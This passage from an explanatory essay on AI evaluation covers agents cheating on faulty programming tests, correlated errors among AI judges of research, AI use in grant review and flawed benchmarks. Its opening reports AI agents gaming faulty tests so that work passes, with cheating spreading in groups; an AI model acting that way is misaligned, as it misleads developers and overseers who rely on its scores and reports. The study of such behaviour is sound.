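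By contrast, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen a cheat accepted. A ranking based only on passed tests would have placed it below the systems that cheated. It may still cheat sometimes, since these results are compatible with a cheating rate of up to 3.5%.

Vaid recommends testing agents in groups as well as alone. It is less clear how often cheating would start in practice, because most of the experiments planted the first cheat and all used programming tasks with a faulty test. But the benchmark audits show that faulty tests are common, and when a test is faulty, a developer who selects systems by score has a reason to prefer the ones that cheat.

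### AI judges of papers and proposals

Funders and journals short of reviewers might use AI systems to judge research, but adding AI judges may provide less new evidence than it seems to. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested AI judges on RewardBench, a benchmark in which the judge picks the better of two answers. The most advanced models were more accurate than the open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. But advanced models from different companies tended to make mistakes on the same pairs, with a correlation of 0.42 between their errors.

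If n judges' errors all have a correlation of r with one another, averaging their votes reduces the noise as much as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.42, six judges are worth about 1.9 independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than 2.4. Errors of an advanced judge and an open-weight judge had a correlation of only 0.07, so a judge of a different type adds more new information. It may also be less accurate, and the most varied panel did not always get the most answers right.

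If all funders relied on similar AI judges, they would probably all reject an unusual proposal that one judge misread, just as employers who share a screening tool tend to reject the same applicants.

These results come from judging pairs of answers, so they don't establish that AI reviewers of research agree more than people do. In an earlier study, Weixin Liang and colleagues (2024) found that comments from OpenAI's GPT-4 overlapped with a human reviewer's about as much as two human reviewers' comments overlapped with each other. For papers in the *Nature* journals, 31% of the points overlapped between GPT-4 and a person, and 29% between two people. But they compared criticisms, not decisions about which papers deserved publication, and much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4.

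Some evidence suggests that AI judges prefer a familiar style. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* found that reward models were better at recognising preferred styles than at checking facts. In *LLM-REVal*, a 2025 simulation of peer review, AI reviewers scored AI-written papers higher than human-written ones. An original researcher who writes in an unusual way could get lower scores, but neither study tested whether AI judges underrate exceptional ideas.

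That would be difficult to test. A judge might give a high rating to a famous paper that reviewers once rejected because the judge's training data includes the paper's later success. A fair test needs proposals written after the training data ends, and then years of waiting to see which ones succeed.

Funders have been cautious about using AI in grant review. In 2023 NIH banned its reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques, mainly to protect confidentiality. Spain's la Caixa Foundation has tried using AI models to flag biomedical proposals that are unlikely to succeed, with people checking the flagged ones. Models trained on a funder's past decisions can learn its mistakes. A funder could look for these mistakes by sending a random sample of flagged proposals to the full panel without telling the panel which ones they are.

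### Where the comparison with institutions breaks down

An AI system is still available after it fails a test. The essay *Every benchmark is broken* compares benchmarks to software, which people improve by reporting and fixing faults, and notes that developers can rerun the models on the corrected tasks. Physicists could therefore discover that Astra's "wrong" answers were right. A funder cannot correct its records in a similar way, because a rejected project usually never produces results.

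Designers can also replace the whole test. First Proof (2026) sets ten new research mathematics problems in each round and deducts marks for wrong answers. In October 2026, thirty experts graded solutions from five systems without knowing which system had written each one. Human graders can recognise a correct proof that differs from the one they expected, but grading takes a lot of expert time. *FrontierMath Erdős* needs neither an answer key nor human graders, because systems must write proofs that a computer program, Lean, can check. This works only where a program can verify success, and a program can't verify the importance of a research proposal.

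Testers can also run the same AI system 30,000 times to look for a rare failure, while no employer can watch an applicant do 30,000 days of work. But developers can try many versions of a system and keep whichever scores best, so a flawed benchmark can quickly do damage. *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has begun publishing reviews of benchmark quality, and that Astra found a way to break one of Epoch AI's own tests, which is based on board games.

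Rerunning a benchmark doesn't undo decisions based on its earlier scores. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* warns that developers use scores to allocate money and choose which models to release, so a faulty benchmark can lead them to neglect a better system. If a developer abandons an unusual design after a poor early score, nobody builds the later versions that a rerun could test.
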